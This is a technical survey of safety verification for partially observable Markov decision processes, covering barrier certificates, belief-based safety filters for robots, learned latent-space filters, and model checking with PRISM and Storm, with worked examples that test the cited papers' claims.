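Another theorem in the paper splits the certificate by action instead, and this one is correct. It uses one function $B_a$ for each action but requires that no $B_a$ increase under any action. Each function is then a complete certificate on its own, so a user needs to find only one, and the split doesn't make any of them easier to find.

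### A Mars rover with an uncertain sensor

The fourth trial uses an interval POMDP. Engineers usually estimate a sensor's accuracy from tests or simulations, so they may know only that it lies between, say, 0.7 and 0.8.

In the program that Ahmadi and colleagues use, each uncertain probability θ is an additional variable in the polynomials. The multiplier with the misprinted sign is meant to restrict θ to its interval.

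The alarm machine's one-step certificate for λ = 0.5 was $B(0,b) = b - 0.2$ and $B(1,b) = 0.64\,(b-0.5)$. It still holds if the alarm is right with a probability θ anywhere in the interval from 0.7 to 0.8, instead of exactly 0.8. An alarm raises the belief most when θ is 0.8, which the certificate already covers. A silence never raises the belief, so $B(1,\cdot)$ is at most $0.64\,(b-0.5)$ afterwards, which is less than $b - 0.2$ for every belief $b$.

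The condition applies to each step separately, so θ may take a different value at each one. The proof therefore also covers a sensor whose accuracy drifts within the interval. If the accuracy is unknown but fixed, the proof covers more than the owner needs, and the bound may be looser than necessary.

The rover moves on a 4×4 grid with two rocks at known positions. Each rock is either good or bad. The rover earns 10 points for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for sampling a bad one and earns 10 for leaving the grid on the right. Before sampling a rock, the rover can check it with a long-range sensor that becomes less accurate with distance. Ahmadi and colleagues adapted this standard test problem by making the sensor's accuracy uncertain and adding a sand dune along the bottom, where the rover may fall. In their version, rock 1 is good and rock 2, at the bottom, is bad.

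The first policy checks the rocks from the starting position and leaves once it is confident enough. The sensor is right with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, and the policy assumes 0.2. The second policy drives closer first. The interval is then 0.32 to 0.42, and the policy assumes 0.42. For both policies, Ahmadi and colleagues looked for lower bounds on the belief in the correct rock types. They compared the results with worst-case values from PRISM and Storm, two programs that compute probabilities by exploring a model's states:

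| Policy and belief | Step | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | PRISM and Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, both rocks right | 10 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| First, both rocks right | 20 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Second, rock 1 good | 10 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Second, rock 2 bad | 20 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Every bound rises with the degree and stays below the value from the model checkers, as a correct lower bound should. At degree three, the bounds are between 0.04 and 0.11 below the model checkers' values.

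But the two methods cannot be measuring the same thing. The barrier theorem covers every sequence of readings. Checking a rock does not change its type, so the average belief stays the same, as with the alarm machine, and at least one sequence must leave the belief no higher than it was at the start. A guarantee of 0.89 for rock 2 would therefore require the rover to be at least 89 per cent sure that the rock is bad before checking anything. Ahmadi and colleagues do not state the starting beliefs, but a rover that sure would have little reason to use a sensor. PRISM and Storm more likely computed an average over the readings, or the probability of identifying the rocks correctly, and either of these can rise as the rover collects data. In that case, the numbers from the certificates are plausible estimates of whichever quantity was computed, but the theorem does not prove them.

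The accuracy figures are also odd. If the sensor can only answer "good" or "bad" and is right 20 per cent of the time, a user who knows this can reverse every answer and be right 80 per cent of the time. An accuracy of 50 per cent is the least useful, so the closer position, with 32 to 42 per cent, would give worse information than the distant one. The probabilities may mean something other than what the paper states.

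An uncertain sensor also creates a mismatch between the belief the certificate bounds and the belief the rover uses to choose its actions. The rover updates its belief with the assumed value of θ because the true value is unknown, while the program uses the belief computed with the true θ. The two beliefs diverge as readings accumulate, and a policy that depends on the first can behave differently from one that depends on the second. A full proof would have to include both, which doubles the number of belief variables.

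For the sand dune, Ahmadi and colleagues require the belief that the rover has slipped to be at most 0.1. They combine the certificate for this requirement with the one for the rocks by taking a weighted average. This can fail because one function may be negative enough to make the average negative where the other is positive. It is also unnecessary, since the two separate certificates already prove both properties.

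A bound on belief does not match the stated goal for the dune, which was that the rover should fall less than 10 per cent of the time. That goal limits the unconditional probability of a fall. The rover's position is observable in this model, so the belief in a slip is 0 until the rover falls and 1 afterwards. Keeping the belief at or below 0.1 along every sequence therefore means that the rover can never fall, which holds only if the policy avoids the dune altogether.

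## Barrier functions that keep robots safe while they act on noisy sensing

Proving a policy safe in advance with a barrier certificate is impractical when the policy is a large neural network or a person with a gamepad. Engineers can instead add a safety filter, a second program that checks each action the policy proposes just before the robot carries it out. The filter uses a barrier function to test each action, then passes safe actions unchanged and replaces the others.

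Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions*, apply this approach to POMDPs. They point out that searching for a certificate becomes intractable in high dimensions, whereas one can write a barrier function directly from the definition of the safe set. The filter also has to handle only the current belief rather than all possible beliefs. However, unlike a certificate, it doesn't guarantee future safety unless someone also proves that a safe action will always be available.

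### Checking one step ahead

A barrier function $h$ is non-negative on the safe beliefs and negative on the others, so its sign is the opposite of a certificate's. If $u(b)$ is the belief in the unsafe states, the simplest choice is $h(b) = \lambda - u(b)$. An action $a$ passes the test at belief $b$ if

$$h(f_a(b,z)) \;\ge\; h(b) - \kappa(h(b)) \quad \text{for every possible observation } z,$$

where κ is an increasing function with $\kappa(0)=0$ and $\kappa(r) < r$ for positive $r$. With $\kappa(r) = cr$ for a constant $c$ between 0 and 1, the safety margin $h$ keeps at least a share $1-c$ of its value at each step. It can shrink towards zero but never becomes negative. A small $c$ makes the filter cautious, because it then objects to any rapid loss of margin.

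If the planned action $a_n$ passes, the robot takes it. Otherwise the filter solves a small optimization:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\ \bigl(r(a) - r(a_n)\bigr)^2 \quad \text{over all actions } a \text{ that pass},$$

where $r(a)$ is the expected immediate reward. "Closest to the plan" therefore means closest in reward, and the replacement may send a robot in a quite different direction.

For the machine whose alarm is right 80 per cent of the time, with λ = 0.5 and $c = 0.6$, a belief in a fault of 0.1 gives a margin of 0.4, of which at least 0.16 must remain. The filter allows listening because an alarm would raise the belief only to 0.308, leaving a margin of 0.192. At 0.308, another alarm would raise the belief to 0.64, so the filter rejects listening and the operator services the machine instead. The filter rejects listening at any belief above 0.117, although listening is safe up to 0.2.

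Ahmadi and colleagues claim that the condition is necessary for safety as well as sufficient, but the same machine is a counterexample to necessity. The policy of servicing it above 0.2 is safe, yet an alarm at 0.2 leads to exactly 0.5. Any barrier function for this safe set is zero at 0.5, while the condition requires a positive margin there for every κ. The error does not make a filter based on the condition unsafe, but the filter may reject safe actions.

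### Three robots and 125 joint actions

In a multi-agent POMDP, several robots share all their observations, without noise or delay, and keep one joint belief. The filter then chooses a joint action, which consists of one action for each robot. Ahmadi and colleagues simulated a drone, a small tracked vehicle and a Segway that had to fetch a sample from unknown terrain. Each robot could stay still or move to one of four neighbouring cells, so there were 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 joint actions. The Segway could not sense its surroundings, so it relied on the other two robots to find the sample and the dangerous cells.

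The safety rule required a 95 per cent probability that each move would take the Segway into a habitable cell. Every cell started with a 50 per cent probability of being habitable, so the Segway could not enter one that the other robots had not examined. In simulation, the Segway reached the sample under the original plan but broke the rule on the way. With the filter, it took a longer route along a wall and also reached the sample. The rule applies to each move separately, so if each of twenty moves barely meets it, the mission avoids an accident only 36 per cent of the time.

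The published algorithm has a more serious gap. To predict the belief after a candidate action, it uses the latest observation, although in the model the next observation comes after the action and depends on it. Suppose the belief in a fault is 0.3 and the alarm has just been silent. If the filter assumes another silence, it predicts that listening will lower the belief to 0.10 and allows it. But if the alarm sounds, the belief rises to 0.63. Checking every possible observation closes the gap but multiplies the 125 belief updates by the number of joint observations.

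A year later, Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2020), in *Barrier Functions for Multiagent-POMDPs with DTL Specifications*, added goals that the robots must eventually reach. For these they use a function $g$ that is negative until the goal is met, and they require

$$g(b_{t+1}) \ge \rho\, g(b_t) + k(1-\rho), \qquad 0 < \rho < 1,\ k > 0.$$

Each step must close at least a fraction $1-\rho$ of the gap between $g$ and $k$, so $g$ becomes non-negative within a known number of steps. Ahmadi and colleagues chose $\rho = 0.99$ and $k = 0.1$, which allows up to 179 steps for a goal that starts at $g = -0.5$.

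In the simulation, the Segway kept receiving the same command. Without the filter, it repeatedly exceeded a 10 per cent limit on the probability of colliding with the tracked vehicle or an obstacle. With the filter, it stayed within the limit and reached the sample. The algorithm still predicts using an observation it has already received, and neither paper gives a failure rate over repeated runs, so the simulations mainly illustrate the method rather than test it.

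### How far to stay from a wall

A robot that moves continuously has infinitely many possible positions, and its belief is usually a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Suppose it estimates its distance from a wall as μ, with standard deviation σ, and the limit on the probability of a collision is λ = 0.01. A normal variable falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean 1 per cent of the time, so the robot needs $\mu \ge 2.33\sigma$. If σ is 0.5 m, μ must be at least 1.16 m, so an estimate of 2 m is enough. If σ is 1 m, μ must be at least 2.33 m, and an estimate of 2 m leaves a collision probability of 2.3 per cent.

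The function $h = \mu - 2.33\sigma$ is a belief control barrier function, a kind that Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, introduced for robots that track their state with a Kalman filter. (In their one-dimensional example the σ term has the wrong sign, which would let a drone fly closer to the wall the less it knew about its position. Their general formula is correct.)

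Between sensor readings, the belief changes predictably. The mean follows the motor commands and the variance grows with the motion noise. The filter requires

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -h,$$

so the margin may shrink at most in proportion to what is left of it. Say the robot approaches the wall at speed $v$, and noise adds 0.1 m² to the variance every second. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, the margin is 0.84 m and σ grows by 0.1 m per second, so the condition becomes $-v - 0.23 \ge -0.84$. The filter reduces a planned speed of 1 m/s to 0.6 m/s and leaves one of 0.4 m/s alone. With σ = 1 the margin is negative, and the same condition makes the robot back away at 0.44 m/s or faster.

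In general, the filter minimizes the squared difference between the planned and actual motor commands, subject to this one linear inequality. This quadratic program is quick to solve. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, it searches over only four motor commands, even though the belief consists of 90 numbers.

A sensor reading changes the belief abruptly, and no motor command can prevent that. Vahs and colleagues work out a case in which the belief's variance is 0.3 before the reading and the sensor's variance is 0.1. A robot at the edge of the safe set has a 9 per cent chance that the reading moves its belief outside the set. The probability of a collision stays at 1 per cent on average over all possible readings. An extra margin can reduce the chance of leaving the safe set to any chosen level. In this case, another 0.47 m of distance reduces it to 1 per cent per reading.

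The guarantee assumes that the Kalman filter's belief is correct. That belief is exact for linear systems with normally distributed noise but approximate for nearly all real robots, and Vahs and colleagues leave the approximation error to future work.

They simulated 100 runs of a wheeled robot around a round obstacle, with a 1 per cent limit on collisions:

| Method | Collisions | Seconds per decision | Seconds to the goal |
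|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function with a bounded estimation error | 3 | 0.0008 | 4.01 |
| Predictive control, planning 40 steps ahead | 3 | 0.35 | 3.35 |
| Belief barrier function | 1 | 0.0008 | 4.10 |
| Belief barrier function with extra margin | 0 | 0.0017 | 4.16 |

The difference between zero and three collisions in 100 runs could easily be chance, and the true collision rate could be as high as 3 per cent even when no collisions were observed. The difference in speed is clear. Predictive control reached the goal sooner and with gentler commands, but Vahs and colleagues could not run it in real time on their drone.

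That drone flew 20 times through a U-shaped corridor where the sensor's noise and update rate varied. It never collided, whereas a barrier function that ignored the uncertainty failed to keep it within the limits. In the last part of the corridor, the drone stopped in front of an obstacle for five to ten seconds before moving slowly around the left side, because a filter based only on the present moment does not plan a detour.

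In another test, a fan blew at the drone while a person tried to steer it out of a box. The drone could measure only its velocity, so the uncertainty in its position grew, and the filter kept it closer and closer to the middle of the box.

### Learned vision with a bounded error

A Kalman filter needs a model of the sensor, which is hard to write down for a camera, so engineers often train a program to estimate the robot's state from images instead. In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) assume that the program's errors never exceed a known bound, but assume nothing about how probable those errors are. The safety filter must choose a command that is safe for every state within that bound of the estimate.

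For the robot at the wall, suppose the estimated distance is 2 m and the error is at most 0.2 m, so the true distance $x$ may be as little as 1.8 m. With $h = x$ and no motion noise, the condition $-v \ge -x$ must hold at every possible distance, which lowers the speed limit from 2 m/s to 1.8 m/s. For more complicated robots, Dean and colleagues avoid checking every state by using Lipschitz constants, which bound how quickly each term of the condition changes with the state. The filter multiplies these constants by the error bound and tightens the condition by the result. Part of this margin grows with the size of the command, because the same error in the state estimate can cause a larger error in the predicted effect of a larger command.

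They also assume that a single measurement determines the state. This assumption rules out much of what makes a POMDP partially observable, such as not being able to tell from a still picture how fast something is moving. Vahs and colleagues drop the assumption but have to trust a probability distribution instead.

Engineers can use the error bound to decide where to collect training images. In Dean and colleagues' model, the error at a state is at most a fixed term plus a term inversely proportional to the square root of the number of nearby training examples. Quadrupling the number of nearby examples therefore halves the second term. States where the filter can tolerate little error need the most examples.

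Dean and colleagues tested the robust barrier function on a simulated Segway. With a constant error of 0.2 in the measured pitch angle, the Segway left the safe set under an ordinary barrier function but stayed inside it under the robust one. The result was the same when a program trained on 800 images estimated the position and pitch. But the largest error in that run was 0.201, above the assumed bound of 0.2, so the theorem does not cover that run. Dean and colleagues also estimated the Lipschitz constants from the steepest slope between neighbouring grid points, which can miss a steeper slope in between.

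### Filters that learn what the state is

For tasks such as cooking, nobody can easily list the state variables at all. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a filter for such cases. It relies on a world model, a neural network that compresses each camera image into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. A classifier, trained on labelled failures, gives every latent state $s$ a safety score $\ell(s)$, which is negative for failures. The filter then learns a function

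$$Q(s,a) = \min\bigl\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr\},$$

where $s'$ is the predicted next latent state. This is the lowest score along the best future that can follow action $a$. If it is too low for the planned action, the robot switches to the action with the highest $Q$. The method is a form of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which works out from which states a controller can still avoid failure.

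Learned safety filters now include barrier functions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes one that Nakamura and colleagues trained on latent states in 2026, which corrects actions smoothly instead of switching to a backup. The paper compares three ways to use safety labels. Engineers can train a classifier on top of a finished world model, include the labels while training the world model, or train a separate image encoder on the labels alone. The paper also warns that a certificate for the latent state does not automatically certify the real system.

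Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, show that a safety filter can fail when its learned latent state poorly represents the hazard. A Franka robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. They trained one reachability filter on ordinary camera images and another on camera and infrared images. In 20 trials each, the camera-only filter failed 85 per cent of the time and the filter with infrared never failed. Temperature is barely visible to an ordinary camera, so the camera-only filter's latent state hardly represented it. In a POMDP, the designer lists the hidden variables and the belief can record uncertainty about them, but a learned latent state may lack the dangerous variable altogether, in which case caution about the other variables doesn't help.

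A classifier can be accurate even when its sensor provides little of the information it needs. One that used only camera images was right about overheating 87 per cent of the time, but Kim and colleagues estimate that the images carried 22 per cent of the information needed to detect it, compared with 80 per cent for infrared.

In a second task, the arm tipped an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera could show a spill after it happened but not whether the bottle was full beforehand. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 20 per cent for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened only once. Training with the extra sensor can help even if the robot later has only the camera, because the model learns to represent the hidden quantity. Kim and colleagues report that their remedies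 improved safety but made the robot more conservative.

World models also go wrong in situations unlike their training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes how they predict harmless outcomes there, which makes the filter overestimate safety and can let even known kinds of failure through. To counter this, *When World Models Lie* (2026) measures the model's prediction errors while the robot runs, uses them to build a set of plausible latent states, and takes the lowest safety value in the set. It builds these sets with adaptive conformal inference, which controls how often they miss the true state over a long run but does not guarantee that the set contains it at any given moment.

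### When no action passes the test

With all these filters, a robot can reach a belief at which no action meets the safety condition. The optimization in the 2019 algorithm for robot teams then has no feasible solution. Vahs and colleagues write that infeasibility is not an issue for their quadratic program, but their definition of a belief barrier function requires that a suitable command always exist, and with real motor limits one may not. For example, when the robot at the wall is at the edge of the safe set with σ = 0.1 m, σ grows by 0.5 m per second until the next reading, so the robot has to retreat at 1.16 m/s. If its top speed is 1 m/s, no command meets the condition. Even a stationary robot can run out of safe positions. In a corridor 2 m wide, with a limit of 1 per cent for each wall, no position is safe once σ exceeds 0.43 m.

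Dean and colleagues handle this by letting the program violate the condition with a large penalty. The robot then always has a command, but the guarantee no longer strictly holds. Reachability filters look further ahead and can intervene while a safe action is still available, as long as their predictions are right. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* addresses the cause with a separate controller that seeks information before the uncertainty becomes too large. On a space-robotics test platform, the robot located itself by bumping into walls. Its belief was a set of sample positions with more than 10,000 numbers in total, and the filter still ran in real time.

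The same paper uses conformal prediction to replace the limit at each moment with one that covers a whole stretch of time. Conformal prediction derives a bound from past samples without assuming a normal distribution. Given 99 measured errors and a new one drawn independently from the same source, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that the new error is no larger than the largest of the 99. An error bound based on such measurements is better supported than a guess such as 0.2, but it fails if the robot moves somewhere its sensors work differently.

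Sensor errors are also rarely independent from one reading to the next, although a Kalman filter normally assumes they are. Suppose a stationary robot averages 100 distance readings, assuming each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. It calculates a standard deviation of 0.05 m for the average and accepts an estimated distance of 0.12 m from the wall as safe. If the sensor also has an unknown constant offset, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, that the model leaves out, averaging does not reduce it. The true probability that the robot has hit the wall is then about 35 per cent, instead of the 1 per cent the model gives.

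A worst-case bound like that of Dean and colleagues does not have this weakness, because it allows the error to be the same every time, as in their test with a constant offset. Conformal prediction can also avoid this weakness if each sample is the worst error of an entire run. Errors within a run may then depend on one another in any way, and only the runs have to be independent. This requires more data, since a 99 per cent guarantee takes at least 99 complete runs instead of 99 readings.

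## Model checking and finite-memory policies as alternatives for POMDPs

Unlike the barrier theorem, PRISM and Storm, the two model checkers from the rover trial, are usually used to compute the maximum probability that the system reaches a bad state at any time, over all policies that see only the observations. If this maximum is below a chosen threshold, every such policy is safe.

Bork, Junges and colleagues (2020) point out in *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* that ordinary model checking lets the adversary see the hidden state, and so guess any secret. In their benchmark Crypt, which has 1,972 states, restricting the adversary to observations lowers the maximum probability of guessing the secret from 1 to 0.33.

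### Counting beliefs instead of sequences

The current belief, the action and the observation together determine the next belief, so a model checker can treat beliefs as the states of a fully observable model, the belief MDP. Two histories that lead to the same belief have the same possible futures, so the checker examines that belief only once.

For the machine whose condition never changes and whose alarm is right 80 per cent of the time, an alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by 4 and a silence divides them by 4, so the order of the readings does not matter. Twenty readings can form $2^{20}$ sequences, about a million, but these lead to only 21 distinct beliefs, because the odds with $k$ alarms among the twenty readings are $4^{2k-20}/9$. Including all the shorter histories raises the number to 41. With so few beliefs, a checker can compute exact answers. For example, the probability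 that the belief in a fault exceeds 0.5 at some point in the twenty readings is 15.6 per cent.

This merging fails when the hidden state changes between readings. Suppose each run turns a sound machine faulty with probability 0.1, and the belief in a fault starts at 0.2. An alarm followed by a silence leaves a belief of 0.32, while a silence followed by an alarm leaves 0.47, because the machine may have broken since the silence. Each sequence of readings can therefore produce a different belief, giving up to about a million beliefs after twenty runs. If the machine's condition is fixed but the sensor's false alarms and missed faults have different probabilities, the order still does not matter, and the number of beliefs rises only from 41 to at most 231.

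Merging is common in practice. All the POMDPs in PRISM's earlier tests had finitely many reachable beliefs. A larger version of Crypt has about 70,000 states but only about 20,000 beliefs, and Storm solved it exactly in 8.5 seconds. A network model with about 20,000 states has about 30 million beliefs and took ten minutes.

### Cutting off the exploration

In many other models the beliefs never stop multiplying, so the checker has to stop somewhere and estimate the rest. Let $V(b)$ be the highest probability of reaching the bad states from belief $b$. At a belief where exploration stops, two simpler calculations enclose it:

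$$\sum_s b(s)\,V^{\sigma}(s) \;\le\; V(b) \;\le\; \sum_s b(s)\,V^{\text{full}}(s).$$

On the right, $V^{\text{full}}(s)$ is the highest probability from state $s$ when the policy can see the state. It is an upper bound because extra knowledge can only help. On the left, $V^{\sigma}(s)$ is the probability under any fixed policy σ that uses only observations. It is a lower bound because the best policy does at least as well. The checker replaces the unexplored part with either bound and solves the finite model that remains. If the resulting upper bound is below the threshold, every policy is safe, and if the resulting lower bound is above it, some policy is unsafe.

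The same method works for rewards, as in this example adapted from *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (Bork, Katoen and Quatmann, 2022). A hidden process finishes with probability 1/2 at each wait. Stopping it earns 1 if it has finished and nothing otherwise. After two waits, the belief that it has finished is 3/4. If exploration is cut off there, the policy "stop now" gives a lower bound of 0.75. Someone who could see the process would wait for it to finish, so the upper bound is 1. Each further wait halves the gap, but the belief never repeats, so exploration would never end on its own.

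Upper bounds based on full knowledge are often too loose, so Storm and PRISM also use a grid of beliefs. A belief in a fault of 0.308 lies between the grid points 0.25 and 0.5, and equals a mix of them with weights 0.77 and 0.23. The same mix of $V(0.25)$ and $V(0.5)$ is at least $V(0.308)$, because it is the value the adversary would get if told which of the two grid beliefs applied, and extra information cannot lower that value. The checker can therefore replace the belief with its neighbours on the grid and still get an upper bound. Storm repeats the calculation with a finer grid wherever the approximation was rough. In one model of rock collection with 6,553 states and infinitely many beliefs, it found the exact minimum cost, 20, in under a minute, because the best policy needed only a small part of the belief space.

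The grid cannot be used for lower bounds in the same way, so Bork, Katoen and Quatmann tried belief clipping, which moves a belief to a nearby grid point and assumes the worst possible value for the probability this removes. An MILP finds the move that removes the least probability. Clipping seldom improved on the bounds from plain cut-offs and was much slower. On the largest network model, it raised the running time from 290 to 6,640 seconds and left the bound unchanged.

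### How wide the gaps are

*Point-based* solvers give both bounds without a regular grid. The value of a fixed plan is the average of its values in the hidden states, weighted by the belief, so it is linear in the belief. The solver collects many such plans and uses the value of the best one at each belief as a lower bound. It concentrates on beliefs that a good policy can reach. *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer, 2020) used one of these solvers, SARSOP, to maximize the probability of completing a task safely.

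The table shows results from both lines of work. Values are probabilities except for the network models, where they are expected rewards.

| Problem | Solver | States | Lower bound | Gap to upper bound | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuelling, 6×6 | Storm | 208 | 0.67 | 0.02 | under 1 |
| Refuelling, 8×8 | Storm | 470 | 0.45 | 0.06 | under 1 |
| Drone, 384 observations | Storm | 1,226 | 0.79 | 0.15 | under 1 |
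| Drone, 761 observations | Storm | 1,226 | 0.86 | 0.11 | under 1 |
| Network, smaller | Storm | about 20,000 | 537 | 21 | 2.3 |
| Network, larger | Storm | about 200,000 | 769 | 50 | 290 |
| Slippery grid, 10×10 | SARSOP | 101 | 0.904 | 0.010 | 207 |
| Drone, 5×5 | SARSOP | 626 | 0.96 | 0.009 | 96 |
| Drone, 7×7 | SARSOP | 2,402 | 0.94 | 0.019 | 12,588 |
| Rover with rocks, 7×7 | SARSOP | 12,545 | 0.979 | 0.0009 | 87 |

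Storm's times cover only the lower bounds, and upper bounds can take far more time or memory. For the first drone problem, a coarse grid gave an upper bound of 0.96 in seven seconds, but a finer one exhausted 32 gigabytes of memory. PRISM finished neither drone problem, and on the smaller refuelling problem it took 4,625 seconds to place the answer between 0.67 and 0.72. Much of the difference is probably because Storm creates grid points only when it reaches them.

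The number of states is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. SARSOP solved the rover problem in a minute and a half, but ran out of memory on a drone problem with a fifth as many states. The rover's position is known and only the quality of a few rocks is uncertain, whereas the drone's belief has to cover every cell where an unseen agent may be, which leads to many more distinct beliefs.

Bouton and colleagues set the solver's discount factor to one, so that late events count as much as early ones. This is right for safety, because discounting understates the probability of a crash far in the future. But Bork and colleagues note that the usual error guarantees of such solvers depend on discounting or on a limited number of steps. Without either, the upper and lower bounds may never meet, even though both are valid.

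One entry in Bouton and colleagues' results looks wrong. For the slippery grid, they also computed the probability of avoiding a certain cell for ever. They explain that the robot must eventually slip into it, which makes the probability zero, but their table gives 0.0099 with no gap. That is about 1/101, and a grid of 100 cells has 101 states in their model. The starting belief probably assigned equal probability to all 101 states, including an extra end state from which the robot can never reach the cell. If so, the other result for this grid may also be off by about 0.01.

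### The same machine, checked both ways

In their rover study, Ahmadi and colleagues compared barrier certificates with PRISM and Storm, although the methods probably computed different quantities. Bouton and colleagues say only that certificates can check a given policy but not produce one. Neither they nor Bork and colleagues ran certificates on their benchmarks.

Model checking and barrier certificates can be compared by hand on the alarm machine, which the operator services whenever the belief in a fault exceeds 0.2. The belief starts at 0.1. A checker can test the property in the barrier theorem by following every possible reading and looking for a belief above λ. Within twenty readings it finds 23 beliefs, the highest of which is 0.308. The straight line $b - 0.5$, used with the weaker step condition, proves only a bound of 0.5. No line of the form $b-\lambda$ can prove a bound of 0.31,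 because beliefs up to 0.31 include 0.2, and an alarm at 0.2 raises the belief to 0.5. The machine never reaches a belief of exactly 0.2 from 0.1, but only exploration takes this into account.

The line also covers every starting belief up to 0.5 and every future step, whereas the checker would have to visit one by one the new, smaller beliefs that long silences keep producing.

### Fixing the controller

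Listing beliefs becomes unnecessary if the policy does not use them. A finite-state controller has a fixed number of memory nodes. At each step it chooses an action from its current node and the latest observation, then moves to another node. Once the controller is fixed, nobody has any choices left to make, and the system and controller together form a Markov chain, which moves by chance alone. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write its transition probabilities as

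$$P(s',n' \mid s,n) = \eta(n' \mid n,z)\sum_a \delta(a \mid n,z)\,T(s' \mid s,a), \qquad z = O(s),$$

where $n$ is the memory node, δ gives the probability of each action and η the probability of each next node. The observation $z$ is a function of the state here, so a noisy reading has to become part of the state.

The machine that breaks with probability 0.1 per run then has four states: working or faulty, with the alarm on or off. A controller with one node can repair the machine after every alarm, while a controller with two nodes can remember one alarm and repair only after a second in a row. Suppose a repair takes one step and leaves the machine working and the alarm off. The Markov chains have at most four and eight states, so a few linear equations give exact long-run results. With one node, repairs take up 21 per cent of the steps, and 2.4 per cent of the runs start with a faulty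 machine. With two nodes, repairs take up only 10 per cent of the steps, but 14 per cent of the runs start with a faulty machine.

Checking a given controller takes little computation because the resulting Markov chain has only as many states as the number of system states times the number of controller nodes. Finding a good controller is harder. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) describes PAYNT, a tool that searches a whole family of controllers at once. It first lets every decision depend on the hidden state. If the best resulting controller makes different decisions for the same observation, PAYNT divides the family and tries again.

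Limited memory can make a policy worse. In the waiting problem, a deterministic controller with five nodes can wait at most four times before it stops, which earns 0.94 on average. Jansen (2020) notes in *AI Safety via Formal Verification* that randomization can partly replace memory. A memoryless controller with a single node, which stops with probability $p$ at every step, earns $(1-p)/(1+p)$ on average, or 0.98 for $p = 0.01$, but it takes far longer on average than the five-node controller.

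A more serious limit is that an exact result for one controller does not cover other policies. The result is enough for an owner who will deploy that controller. An owner worried about an intruder needs an upper bound over all policies, because nobody can assume that an intruder has only five memory states. Searching through controllers cannot provide this bound, but belief exploration can.

### Controllers extracted from recurrent networks

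A recurrent neural network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next as memory. Such networks often make good policies for POMDPs, but they are hard to verify. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, point out that SMT and MILP encodings require exponentially growing computation and work only for networks built from ReLUs. They therefore convert the network into a finite-state controller and verify the controller instead.

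The conversion inserts a small network that compresses the hidden state into $B$ numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1. This leaves at most $3^B$ memory nodes, or 27 for $B = 3$. Carr and colleagues then run the modified network in simulation and record which node follows each node after each action and observation. These records become the controller's memory table, and the network's output supplies the action probabilities. A model checker then tests the controller on the POMDP.

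The proof holds even if the extracted controller does not copy the network faithfully, because the checker examines the controller itself. The guarantee does not extend to the network, so the owner must deploy the controller instead.

If the controller fails, the owner can either give it more memory or train the network further. Carr and colleagues choose between these options by measuring how random the controller's choices are in the states that matter most for the failure. They use entropy, scaled so that a uniformly random choice among all actions scores 1. Choosing between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.47.

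The paper is inconsistent about what to do when the score is high. Its introduction says a high score is a sign that the network is guessing and needs more training, but the procedure it describes adds memory instead. Jansen's slides also contain both versions. The first is more plausible, since extra memory cannot help a network that has not learned what to do. But the score alone may not show which remedy is needed. The controller can also look undecided because rounding merges two hidden states that require different actions, and in that case more memory is the right remedy.

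Carr and colleagues report that their method scales up to three orders of magnitude further than established POMDP solvers and comes within 2 per cent of the best known values. Jansen cautions that the results are not optimal.

Hudák and colleagues extended the approach in 2026 with a system called Lexpop. It trains the network by reinforcement learning on many simulations run in parallel, without using the model's equations. It then learns a controller only from samples of the network's behaviour. One of its two extraction methods lets the user choose the controller's size. Storm then computes the controller's exact value. Hudák and colleagues report that Lexpop outperforms existing solvers on problems with large state spaces.

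### When the model itself is uncertain

All these results assume that the model's probabilities are correct. Interval POMDPs and hidden-model POMDPs relax this assumption. A hidden-model POMDP is a finite list of complete models, any of which may be the true one. For both kinds, a robust controller has to do well in the worst case the model allows.

A list of models and a set of intervals can give different answers for the same controller. Suppose the list has two models, in which the alarm is right 70 or 80 per cent of the time, whatever the machine's condition. For the controller that waits for two alarms, the share of runs that start with a fault is 17.8 per cent at the lower accuracy and 14.0 per cent at the higher, so the worst case is 17.8 per cent. Now suppose the accuracies for sound and faulty machines can each lie anywhere between 70 and 80 per cent. The share then rises to 18.4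 per cent in the worst case, where the alarm is 70 per cent accurate on faulty machines and 80 per cent accurate on sound ones. Higher accuracy on sound machines makes the result worse because false alarms sometimes prompt a useful repair. Intervals are therefore more cautious, but a list is better if the owner knows which errors occur together.

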